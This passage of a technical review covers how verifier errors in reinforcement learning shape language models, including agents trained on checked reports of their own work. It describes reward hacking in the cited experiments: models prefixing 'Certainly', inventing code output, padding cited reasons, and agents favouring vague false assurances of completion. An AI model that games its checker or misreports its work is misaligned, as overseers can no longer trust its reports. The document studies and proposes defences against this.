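Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula that separates noise from bias. They study how common a trait is in a model's outputs, such as the length of a report or the use of confident language. Let s measure the trait in one output, and let ω be the factor by which a training update multiplies that output's probability. If the way of measuring the trait stays the same, its average level changes by

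ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads when outputs that have it become more likely, whether or not the trait caused the reward.

As a simplification, suppose an update raises each report's probability in proportion to its reward, and write the reward as a + J × accuracy + e, where e is the remaining error. The change in the trait is then proportional to

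J × Cov(accuracy, s) + Cov(e, s)

If e is unrelated to the trait, the second term is zero on average and the error is only noise. If e tends to be higher for reports with the trait, the reward is biased and the trait spreads even if it has nothing to do with accuracy. A low error rate doesn't rule this out, because training can reinforce a small preference thousands of times.

The first term can also cause problems, even with a perfect checker. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarded only correct answers and included a suggested answer in each question. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Similarly, training could reinforce a confident style because confident reports are usually accurate, and the model could then use that style in inaccurate reports.

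#### What errors might depend on

Several properties of a report could turn claim errors into bias:

| Property | How errors might depend on it | What training would favor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim type | The checker passes false assurances of success more often than false file counts | Broad assurances |
| Length | Each true claim adds a chance of a false fail, or the extractor invents one claim per report | Short reports in the first case, long ones in the second |
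| Wording | The extractor discards ambiguous sentences | Vague language for anything that may be false |
| Position in the log | The checker overlooks evidence from early in a long session | Reports about only the last few steps |

FaithDetector's published error rates cover all claims together, so they don't show how large any of these effects are. Suppose its false-pass rate were 5% for file counts and 21% for assurances that the task is complete, and that false claims were split equally between the two. The average would still be 13%. But with the all-or-nothing reward, a report with nine true claims and one false one would pass 4% of the time if the false claim were a count and 17% of the time if it were an assurance. Training would favor false assurances over false counts, although false assurances are usually more harmful.

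False fails can also create preferences. FaithDetector rejected the lock-file claim, which suggests that it applies a stricter rule than the annotators did to the normal side effects of a command. An agent trained with that rule could learn to stop mentioning side effects, or to list the directory after every installation. Listing the directory would be useful, but a developer can't predict from the error rate alone which habit to expect.

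Adding true but trivial claims can also raise the share reward, even when every claim is checked correctly. A report with eight true and two false claims scores 0.80, and adding ten trivial true claims raises the score to 0.90. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds this weakness in an existing reward called FactGRPO, which gives a supported claim the same credit whether or not it answers the question.

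#### Error rates that move during training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, while systematic errors also depend on the question or on a feature of the answer, such as a particular word. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic error rates can change because the model may learn to produce or avoid the feature.

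Suppose 10% of an agent's false claims are vaguely worded, and the checker passes half of the vague ones and 9% of the rest. Its false-pass rate is then 13%. If training makes 90% of the false claims vague, the rate rises to 46% and J falls from 0.85 to 0.52, even though the checker hasn't changed.

How far this goes depends partly on how often the feature appears at the start, since the model can't learn to exploit something it never writes. It also depends on what Egashira and colleagues call the feature's conditional advantage. They calculate it by scoring answers with a perfect checker, adjusting each score relative to other answers to the same question, and averaging the adjusted scores of answers that have the feature. A positive value means the feature tends to accompany good answers. If a common feature has a negative value, rewarding it reinforces bad answers, so two features with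 the same initial error rate can have very different effects.

Developers can look for such preferences before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test texts of known quality and used them to measure each faulty checker's selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two texts, counting ties as half. They also measured whether a checker scores texts too high or too low on average. In the earlier comparison of ten true claims with eight true and two false, the selection error under the share reward is about 3.6%.

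Selection error alone doesn't separate noise from bias. Randomly flipping 30% of the extracted items gave a selection error of 31%, while a checker that didn't penalize citing irrelevant reasons gave 21%. Yet in the training runs, models learned to exploit the second checker, while random errors only weakened the reward signal. A test for bias therefore needs pairs of reports that are equally accurate but differ in one property, such as length or vagueness.

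### Errors that a group of attempts shares

The reports in a GRPO group describe attempts at the same task, so they often make the same claims and rely on similar evidence. In a group of eight, if the checker misreads a staging server's health check in one report, it may well misread it in the other seven. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem in test suites for code, which accept the same wrong programs every time those programs appear.

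An error that adds the same amount to all eight rewards disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. If a fraction ρ of the error variance is common to the whole group, only the remaining 1 − ρ affects how the reports compare. Shared errors can therefore be less harmful than independent ones, but only if they affect every report equally.

Suppose four of the eight reports falsely claim that the fix is live, and the other four correctly say that the agent didn't confirm it. If the checker's errors are independent, it passes 13% of the false claims, and the honest reports usually do better. If the errors are completely shared, it catches all four false claims on 87% of tasks and passes all four on the other 13%. The average over tasks is the same, but on that 13% the honest reports gain nothing from being right about the server, however many attempts the developer adds. Repeating the tasks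 later won't help either if the same misreading recurs.

False fails shared across reports can also reward a report for leaving out a true claim. Suppose eight equally honest reports describe the same work, and the checker always rejects the true claim about the lock file. A report with ten claims, including that one, scores 0.90, while a report that omits it passes 9 out of 9 and scores 1.00. If only one report omits the claim, GRPO gives that report an adjusted reward of +2.47.

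#### How strong is the correlation?

The correlation of 0.53 that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from Xin (2026), *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*. Xin had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produce eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and used rule-based programs to compare the answers with an answer key. The estimated correlation between errors within a group of eight answers to the same problem was 0.530, with a 95% interval of 0.500 to 0.560. Eight answers therefore carry as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones, according to the design-effect formula, 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53).

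The 1.7 describes how precisely a group's average error is known. It doesn't mean that GRPO can compare only 1.7 answers, because the shared part of an error may cancel in the comparison.

The correlation varied with the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. This could be because a program that can't read a certain kind of expression would reject it in every attempt.

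Xin acknowledges that differences in difficulty between problems could also explain the correlation. Suppose a checker errs on 2% of the answers to four fifths of the problems and on 67% of the answers to the rest, and that errors on the same problem are otherwise independent. Difficulty alone then produces a correlation of 0.53 across all problems, the same as Xin's figure. Separating the answers by form removes only part of this effect, because difficulty also varies among problems whose answers are all fractions.

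Xin calculated the 0.53 correlation from the programs' verdicts and the answer key, not from the 5,556 human labels collected for another part of the study. Without an independent judgment of each answer, it is hard to tell a checker's mistake from a wrong answer by the model. Because a model tends to get the same problem right or wrong repeatedly, the correlation may partly measure how consistently the model solves each problem.

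The share of groups with identical rewards is ambiguous in the same way. It was 65% to 67%, compared with about 10% if every answer had the same independent chance of passing, but differences in difficulty would produce a large gap even with a perfect checker. Swapping one rule-based program for another changed the sign of at least one adjusted reward in at most 0.83% of groups. The four programs therefore agreed closely on these signs, but they may share mistakes.

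Xin argues that the overall correlation matters for training whatever its cause. This is true of the amount of noise within groups, because a fraction 1 − ρ of the error variance remains there under either explanation. But the cause affects how a developer should fix the problem. If the checker fails on one kind of evidence, a better rule for that evidence may be enough, whereas if error rates differ between tasks for many reasons, the developer has to measure J separately for different kinds of tasks.

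The average J can be high even when the reward favors false claims on some tasks. If the checker passes 60% of false claims but only 50% of true ones on a task, J is −0.10 there, and training on that task makes false reports more likely. If such tasks made up 5% of the total and J was 0.90 on the rest, the average J would still be 0.85.

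## Training experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers

To test predictions like these, researchers choose a task on which a program, called a verifier, can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. They corrupt the verifier's verdicts at a known rate, train a model on the corrupted rewards, and then measure the model's accuracy with the intact verifier.

Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics, code or logic puzzles, where an answer gets a single verdict or a few test results. They have no claim extractor, and the verifier never has to judge anything like a vague assurance. The models are also small, mostly under ten billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a model from the Qwen family, and that nobody had yet studied the verification of agents' work in training. The experiments can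 therefore show which patterns of error are dangerous, but not how much a 13% false-pass rate would reduce honesty.

### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad and colleagues predicted that the sign of J determines whether a model improves or gets worse. To test this, they trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at rates that gave different values of J. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

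Their other prediction, that errors change only the speed of learning, not the final result, is harder to confirm. With clean rewards the model reached 20.8%. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes. But training lasted only two passes through the problems, so the noisy runs may have been too short to reach the same result.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether more compute closes the gap by training two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with increasing numbers of attempts per problem. The gap persisted, and each increase helped less than the one before. This is evidence that adding attempts does not make up for a bad verifier. It is a weaker test of Rad and colleagues' theory, because extra attempts make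 each update more precise but don't add more updates.

El Mansouri and colleagues found that random verifier errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates. Their runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the original model, which in theory lowers the final accuracy. They also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so the training setup probably explains part of the loss.

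The effect of verifier errors also depends on the model being trained. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

### Flipping one verdict or a whole group

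In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on 374 Python problems, each with three unit tests (small programs that check the answer). The model made 16 attempts at each problem. The reward was the share of tests passed, which resembles the share of claims that pass.

They flipped 10% of the test results in four ways. The table gives the best average reward on 90 other problems, measured with the real tests:

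| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result for all attempts at a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all attempts at a problem | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every result for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's result for one attempt | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The last four rows have the same error rate per test result, so J is 0.8 in each. But errors that affected attempts separately reduced performance by about 3 to 5 points, while errors shared by the whole group reduced it by about 1 point or less. Most settings had only one or two runs, so smaller differences in the table mean little.

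The arithmetic of GRPO explains why flipping every verdict in a group does so little damage. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO adjusts these rewards to about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If all four verdicts flip, each adjusted reward changes sign but keeps its size. When this happens 10% of the time, the average update is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the clean one and still points in the right direction. Flipping only the second verdict gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, so a wrong answer earns the same reward as the right one and more than the other two wrong answers.

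For agent reports, an isolated mistake about one claim in one report resembles the last row. A misreading that affects the same claim in every report resembles the third row, except that Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, whereas a real checker may misread the same evidence every time.

An earlier version of the study became known for finding that models tolerate up to about 15% noise when the noise flips whole groups. The revised version has more runs and reports no threshold. Average late-training reward was within 1 point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20%, although the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 30% noise, the average was about 2 points below the clean result. The best score fell by 8 points at 40% noise and by 30 points at 50%.

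Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's reward on the real tests peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the code that passed the real tests, so a low false-fail rate wasn't enough to prevent the second model's decline. They did only one training run with each judge, and the judges differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which kind of error caused the worse result.

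### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues do this in four steps, shown here with their figures for AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics answers:

1. Set aside a fifth of the training problems, about 1,494 for GSM8K. Keep half of the correct answers and spoil the other half by changing numbers.
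2. Run the verifier on both halves. AceMath passed 2.0% of the spoiled answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones, so J is 0.588.
3. During training, subtract the false-pass rate from each reward and divide by J. A pass becomes (1 − 0.020) / 0.588 = 1.67 and a fail becomes −0.03. A correct answer then earns 0.608 × 1.67 − 0.392 × 0.03 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one earns 0.
4. Subtract the group's average and, in GRPO, divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation. The estimate starts from the variance of the corrected rewards and removes the part that random errors add.

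These are some of the results on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO and artificial errors:

| Model | False passes, false fails | Clean rewards | Not corrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

With AceMath's real errors, the correction raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% and Qwen's from 70.9% to 73.2%. On programming problems, with a verifier that passed 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

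The correction always helped in these comparisons, but some of the gains may be chance. One sign is that Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones, though El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also discourages overfitting. Their test of GRPO with only the third step is a clearer sign, because they prove that this step alone leaves the adjusted rewards unchanged. With one verifier, accuracy was 76.5% without any correction, 72.8% with the third step alone and 79.1% with the full method. If the first two runs had the same adjusted rewards, the 3.7-point difference between them shows how much equivalent runs can vary, and it is larger than the full method's gain over no correction. El Mansouri and colleagues instead read the drop as evidence that the method needs both parts.

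The calibration step would also need care with agent reports. Changing "four tests" to "five tests" produces a false claim that is easy to catch. The false-pass rate measured on such claims would be a poor estimate of how often the verifier passes false assurances such as "All the requested changes are complete."

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The backward correction works like El Mansouri and colleagues' third step and needs both error rates. Dividing by J also magnifies the noise, which is a problem when J is small.

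Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false-fail rate, b, and doesn't require dividing by J. One such weighting gives each pass a weight of b and each fail a weight of −(1 − b). If b is 0.2, a correct answer has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With a false-pass rate of 0.1, an incorrect answer averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.70, which is −J. Training therefore makes incorrect answers less likely and, on average, neither rewards nor punishes correct ones, so the share of correct answers grows. Cai and colleagues report that models learn faster with this version and that training stays stable under heavier noise.

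To estimate b during training, they send about 10% of a rule-based verifier's rejections to a small language model and count how many the model overturns. In a test where the false fails depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the correction raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Correcting the verdicts themselves works about as well. *TinyV* (2025) found that a rule-based verifier wrongly rejected answers in about 20% of attempts. It adds a small model that rechecks rejected answers and restores the reward if they are correct. Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. Rechecking rejected claims in agent reports would be just as easy, but it can't catch claims that were wrongly accepted.

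### Errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid

These corrections assume that errors occur at random. Egashira and colleagues instead made the verifier's errors depend on features of the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer. With correct rewards, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

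| Error | What the models learned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random false passes or false fails (20% or 50%) | Correct arithmetic, but more slowly | Mostly delay |
| False fail if the answer uses a common mathematical notation | To avoid the notation | Delay |
| False fail if the answer is in English | Qwen answered in Chinese, and OLMo repeated words in a way that fooled the language detector | Longer delay |
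| False pass if the number is close enough | To give approximate answers | Plateau |
| False pass if the answer contains "Certainly" | To begin with "Certainly" | Plateau |
| False pass if the answer contains "python" | To write code and invent its output | Collapse |

In one set of runs, Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with clean rewards, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". A model can write "Certainly" before a correct calculation, but a model that can't run code has to make up the output of its Python program.

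J at the start of training did not predict the worst outcome, collapse, or the most surprising recovery. When the verifier rejected answers in English, the false-fail rate began close to 100%, so J was close to zero, yet both models learned the arithmetic. Training can collapse even when the false-pass rate starts very low, since the rate rises as the model learns to produce the rewarded feature.

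A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate model. When one verifier accepted numbers slightly above or below the right answer, accuracy plateaued. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept errors on one side only, which halved the range of wrong answers that could pass. This led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward now pushed every answer in the same direction. A checker of agent reports that accepts overstated test counts but rejects understated ones could encourage exaggeration in the same way.

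The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers to see which features are dangerous. Common phrases caused collapse if they tended to appear in wrong answers and a plateau if they tended to appear in right ones. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers usually died out before the model could exploit them. Developers could run a similar check before training by counting how often an agent writes "successfully" or "should now work" and comparing the accuracy of reports with and without those phrases.

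Using a perfect verifier once every ten steps meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it every other step. In most cases, the models still kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. For agent reports, an equivalent approach might be to include some training tasks where a program can check the claims against a saved copy of the system. These results suggest that a small share of such tasks might be enough to counter a mild bias but not a severe one.

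Not every systematic error can be exploited. Zhang studied the incomplete tests that come with a real set of Python problems. These tests accepted 15.3% of attempts that a stricter set rejected, though only about half of those attempts were wrong. The incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed, and false passes didn't become more common over 800 training steps. The model apparently didn't learn a general way to write wrong programs that passed.

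### Wrong answer keys that match the model's own mistakes

Errors can also come from the answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined a data set that other researchers had used to show that models can learn from entirely wrong answers. It consisted of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems. In a sample of 20, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program hadn't recognized an equivalent form.

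Zhu and Kang used language models and manual checks to remove the correct answers, 16.4% of the total, and then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with a correct answer key, and no better than when they rewarded the model only for putting its answer in a box. The loss in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong answers in the key, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

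Cai and colleagues' forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO when half the answer key was wrong. Gupta and Joshi add that it failed even when it had the true error rates. The likely reason is that J can be positive on average but negative on some problems. Where the key is wrong, a correct answer always fails, so if 30% of the model's wrong answers match the key, J is −0.30. A correction based on the average strengthens the harmful updates from these problems along with the useful updates from the others.

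An agent and its checker could cause the same problem by misunderstanding a tool in the same way. If both read the misleading summary line in Yang and colleagues' Biome example as a clean result, the agent would earn a reward for reporting "All clean" and lose it for reporting the formatting error. Using a different language model as the checker might not help much, because the errors of Kohli's nine models were strongly correlated.

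Zhu and Kang found similar damage from ordinary human mistakes. They corrected 372 of 600 examples in a data set for turning questions into database queries. Training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones, across five models.

These results are consistent with the studies in which models tolerated a lot of noise, because random flips favor no particular wrong answer, while a key built from the model's own mistakes rewards errors the model already tends to make.

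### Are false passes or false fails more harmful?

Rad and colleagues found that, at the same J, false passes did slightly more harm than false fails. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found the opposite, and recommend reducing false fails before spending more on computing.

The accuracy of the models may explain the difference. According to the formula for the strength of GRPO's signal in the previous section, the two kinds of error do their damage at different stages. Here is that strength, relative to a perfect verifier, for two verifiers that both have a J of 0.7:

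| Share of attempts that are correct | 30% false passes, no false fails | 30% false fails, no false passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.43 |

When most attempts are wrong, false passes make the few real successes hard to pick out. False fails likewise obscure the few real failures when most attempts are right. Rad and colleagues' model got only about a fifth of its problems right even with clean rewards, so false passes should have done it more harm than false fails. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used GSM8K, where small models in El Mansouri and colleagues' clean runs were right 66% to 78% of the time, so false fails should do more harm there.

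This explanation fits both results, but the studies also differed in task and model. False fails can also remove every positive example for a problem, which is a serious loss for a model that rarely succeeds. In *TinyV*'s data, the rule-based verifier found no correct attempt on 50% of problems early in training, while the true figure was 35%, so the remaining 15% of problems lost all their positive examples. The table leaves out this effect because it describes very large groups.

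Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their design can't show which kind of error does more harm. A false-fail error changed every result in a group of attempts to a fail, and a false-pass error changed every result to a pass. Either way, all the attempts earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from the group. In an earlier version of their paper, they advised developers to put precision first, but in the revised version they say the experiment can't support a general preference.

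For agent reports, whether false passes or false fails do more harm probably depends on whether the errors are random. Most claims in the reports that Yang and colleagues studied were true, which puts those reports near the bottom of the table, where random false fails do more harm. But if the errors are systematic, the agent can learn to exploit false passes, whereas it mostly learns to avoid false fails. A low false-fail rate should help an honest agent learn faster, but the checker can keep the agent honest only if it has no predictable false passes.

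*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes learning from a verifier's rejections and treating its passes as unlabeled. In its tests, a rejection was strong evidence that an answer was wrong, but a pass was much less informative. Public tests for code caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs, rule checks on logic puzzles caught 35% to 56% of wrong solutions, and a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9% to 13% of wrong ones. In an agent report, a rejection would be similarly trustworthy when the log contradicts the claim, but not when the claim merely lacks evidence, like the one about the lock file.

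### What a training study should report

From the studies in their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They compare only the direction of the results because the studies differ too much to compare effect sizes. They also note that a more accurate verifier doesn't always produce a much better model. One verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based program on fixed answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

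They propose a reporting protocol for future experiments. The left column below lists its main items that apply here, and the right column adapts them to agent reports:

| Report | For agent reports |
|---|---|
| The verifier's version and settings, and the separate grader used for evaluation | Models and prompts for the extractor and checker, and a different method for the final evaluation |
| Both error rates on the model's own answers, at the start and end of training | Human labels for early and late reports, including dropped claims |
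| True accuracy beside the training reward | The share of false claims in a fixed number of reports at each stage |
| Best and final results, from several runs and model families | The same |
| Results for each category | Separate figures for counts, explanations and claims of completion |
| Runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone | Runs that reward reports at random, or for having the right headings and length |
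| An audit of the answer key | A check that the logs are complete |

The runs with random or format-only rewards can change the conclusion, though they are easy to overlook. In one surveyed study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Without the random-reward run, a developer could have credited the verifier with the whole 29.1-point gain.

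## Training experiments with rewards built from extracted claims

Arunkumar and colleagues ran the closest test of how invented or dropped claims affect a model in training, which the experiments with mathematics and code can't show. They trained models to explain decisions, using a reward based on a program's list of the reasons in each explanation. Each faulty reward had one broken stage, and an intact version scored the same explanations for comparison.

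### A reward for citing the right reasons

The decisions come from an authorization gate, a set of rules that allows or blocks an agent's actions. Each request to the gate has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the data contain passwords. Each feature has only a few possible values, so a program can compute the gate's decision for all 124,416 possible requests.

That makes it possible to calculate which features a decision depends on. Suppose a gate's only rule blocks interns from sending passwords to public websites. When the gate blocks such a request, the role, the passwords and the destination together guarantee the decision, whatever the other seven features are, and no two of these three would be enough. Arunkumar and colleagues call such a set a minimal sufficient reason, and some decisions have several.

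The model explains a decision in two to four sentences, and a pattern-matching program lists the features it cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The reward is their F1 score, with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision. If an explanation of the blocked request cites the three relevant features and three irrelevant ones, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its reward is 0.67.

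This reward measures whether an explanation gives the right reasons, not whether its statements are true, since a feature can accurately describe the request and still be irrelevant. The reward is exact only if the pattern-matching program reads the explanations correctly, and Arunkumar and colleagues checked the program with a language model but not with people.

### Auditing each faulty reward

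Before training, the researchers measured each reward's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two texts, on explanations of 60 requests. Some explanations cited exactly the right features. Others cited half of the right features, all ten features, no features, or only irrelevant ones, and some gave the wrong decision. A reward is optimistic if its faulty score is higher than the true score on average, and pessimistic if it is lower.

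They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each reward. The table gives the true reward at the end of training, measured on 96 decisions by gates that the model hadn't seen in training. The true reward at the start was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two separate runs.

| Reward | Selection error | Average gap | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
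| Extraction noise, 5% per feature | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Extraction noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Related features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing from the verifier's copy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
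| Language model as extractor | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

These selection errors come from a second audit, on the gates used for training, and differ slightly from the 31% and 21% given earlier. The researchers ran that audit after the training runs in the table but before the replication runs described below, so its match with the results in the table is not a prediction.

### Extraction noise

The noisy rewards flip each feature's status on the extracted list with a fixed probability, which removes some cited features and adds some uncited ones. At a 15% flip probability, the list for an explanation that cites four of the ten features omits 0.6 of them on average and includes 0.9 features that the explanation didn't cite.

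A small error rate per feature affects a large share of explanations. At 15% noise, the chance that none of the ten features is flipped is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, so about 80% of explanations contain at least one flip. That share is 40% at 5% noise and 97% at 30%. Noise of 15% per feature is therefore much more severe than flipping the verdict on 15% of whole answers, as some of the mathematics and code experiments did.

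With 5% noise, the model still improved almost as much as with the exact reward, which gave an average of 0.871. With 15% or 30% noise, it ended below its starting point. In theory, random errors weaken the signal but leave its average direction intact, which alone wouldn't make a model worse. A likely cause is that noise gives equally good explanations different scores, so the model is updated even when there is nothing to learn. With the exact reward, 11 of the 150 steps in one run and 24 in the other produced no update because all eight explanations had the same score. With noise, every step produced an update.

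The damage also depended on the training setup. An earlier version used smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. In that version, 15% noise reduced the true reward to 0.083, and one run with the exact reward fell to 0.401.

In audits of recent extractors, between 0.2% and 4% of listed claims were unfaithful, so the 5% run is closest to current practice. But the errors in that run are independent of the explanation's content, so the model cannot exploit them.

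### Rewards that taught the model to cite too much

The sufficiency reward measures only how nearly the cited features guarantee the decision, so citing more features can never lower it. Over training, the average number of features the model cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, its explanations of unseen decisions scored 0.940 on the faulty reward, while their true reward had fallen to 0.667.

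One explanation from the last step cited eight features as reasons the gate had blocked an intern's email, including the intern's role, lack of authentication and earlier violations. Only three of the eight mattered. Its precision was therefore 3/8 and its recall was 1, for a true reward of 0.55, but the sufficiency reward gave it a perfect score.

The recall-only reward, which leaves out precision, had a similar effect. Citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4, and the faulty score reached 0.974 while the true reward fell to 0.692. In these three runs, the explanations became shorter but contained more citations, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the change.

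The model trained for sufficiency also padded its citations on real access policies it hadn't trained on. Its recall was 0.965 because it cited nearly everything. It also had the highest average F1 of the six models tested, though the differences in F1 were within the margin of error. The padding was visible only in the separate figures for precision and recall.

The equivalent mistake for agent reports would be to reward a report for covering the important facts without penalizing anything else it contains. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to any such reward.

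### Faults that did little harm

With a language model, Claude Haiku, as the extractor, the final true reward was 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. Before training, this extractor had rated the model's explanations at 0.884 when their true average was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. The audit showed that the extractor usually ranked explanations correctly, which predicted the training result better than the researchers' expectation did.

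This is encouraging but limited evidence for using language models as extractors. It comes from one run of 150 steps, and choosing from ten known features is much easier than listing every claim in free text.

Deleting a rule from the verifier's copy of the gate also did little harm, although it made the verifier score the trained models' explanations more than 0.3 too low. The error lowered the scores of competing explanations by similar amounts, so it mostly canceled out within each group.

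The decision-only reward failed because the model almost always stated the decision correctly. All eight explanations in a group usually received the full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. A reward that checks only whether an agent's report correctly says "success" or "failure" could stop working for the same reason, long before the report's details are accurate.

### What the replication confirmed

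Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training software. Here "damage" is the final true reward with the exact reward minus the final true reward with the faulty one:

| Reward | Damage, original runs | Damage, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.204, 0.232 | 0.083, 0.093 |
| Recall only | 0.179 | 0.122 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.051 | 0.024, 0.001 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.193, 0.223 | 0.018, 0.012 |
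| Noise, 30% | 0.230 | 0.071, 0.068 |
| Decision only | 0.158 | 0.019, 0.094 |
| One rule missing | −0.003, 0.031 | −0.006, −0.013 |

The size of the damage from the sufficiency reward did not replicate. Over ten variations of the second setup, it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, less than half of the original. The researchers tested whether the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision or the amount of training explained the difference, and none of them did. The harm from 15% noise almost disappeared.

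The padding did replicate. In all ten variations, the model cited more features with the sufficiency reward than with the exact reward. The damage was also positive in all ten, and in seven it was more than two standard errors above zero.

The researchers conclude that optimistic rewards do more harm than pessimistic ones with the same selection error. In the original runs, this holds only after adjusting for steps that produced no update. The sufficiency reward and 15% noise had similar selection errors and did similar damage, but a third to almost half of the sufficiency reward's steps produced no update. The replication is better evidence because sufficiency did several times as much damage as 15% noise even without the adjustment. After the adjustment, optimistic errors were 2.3 times as harmful in the original runs and 3.2 times as harmful in the replication, but the 95% interval for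 the replication runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

A more capable model may also find exploits that a weaker one misses. When the researchers gave Phi-3.5-mini more preparatory training, the damage from the sufficiency reward rose from 0.017 to 0.087. This difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

### Factuality training: accurate answers that miss the question

Other researchers have trained models with rewards from real extractors and checkers. Their studies show what models learn when the reward is a count of supported claims. However, the researchers didn't plant any errors, and the models answered general questions instead of reporting on their own work.

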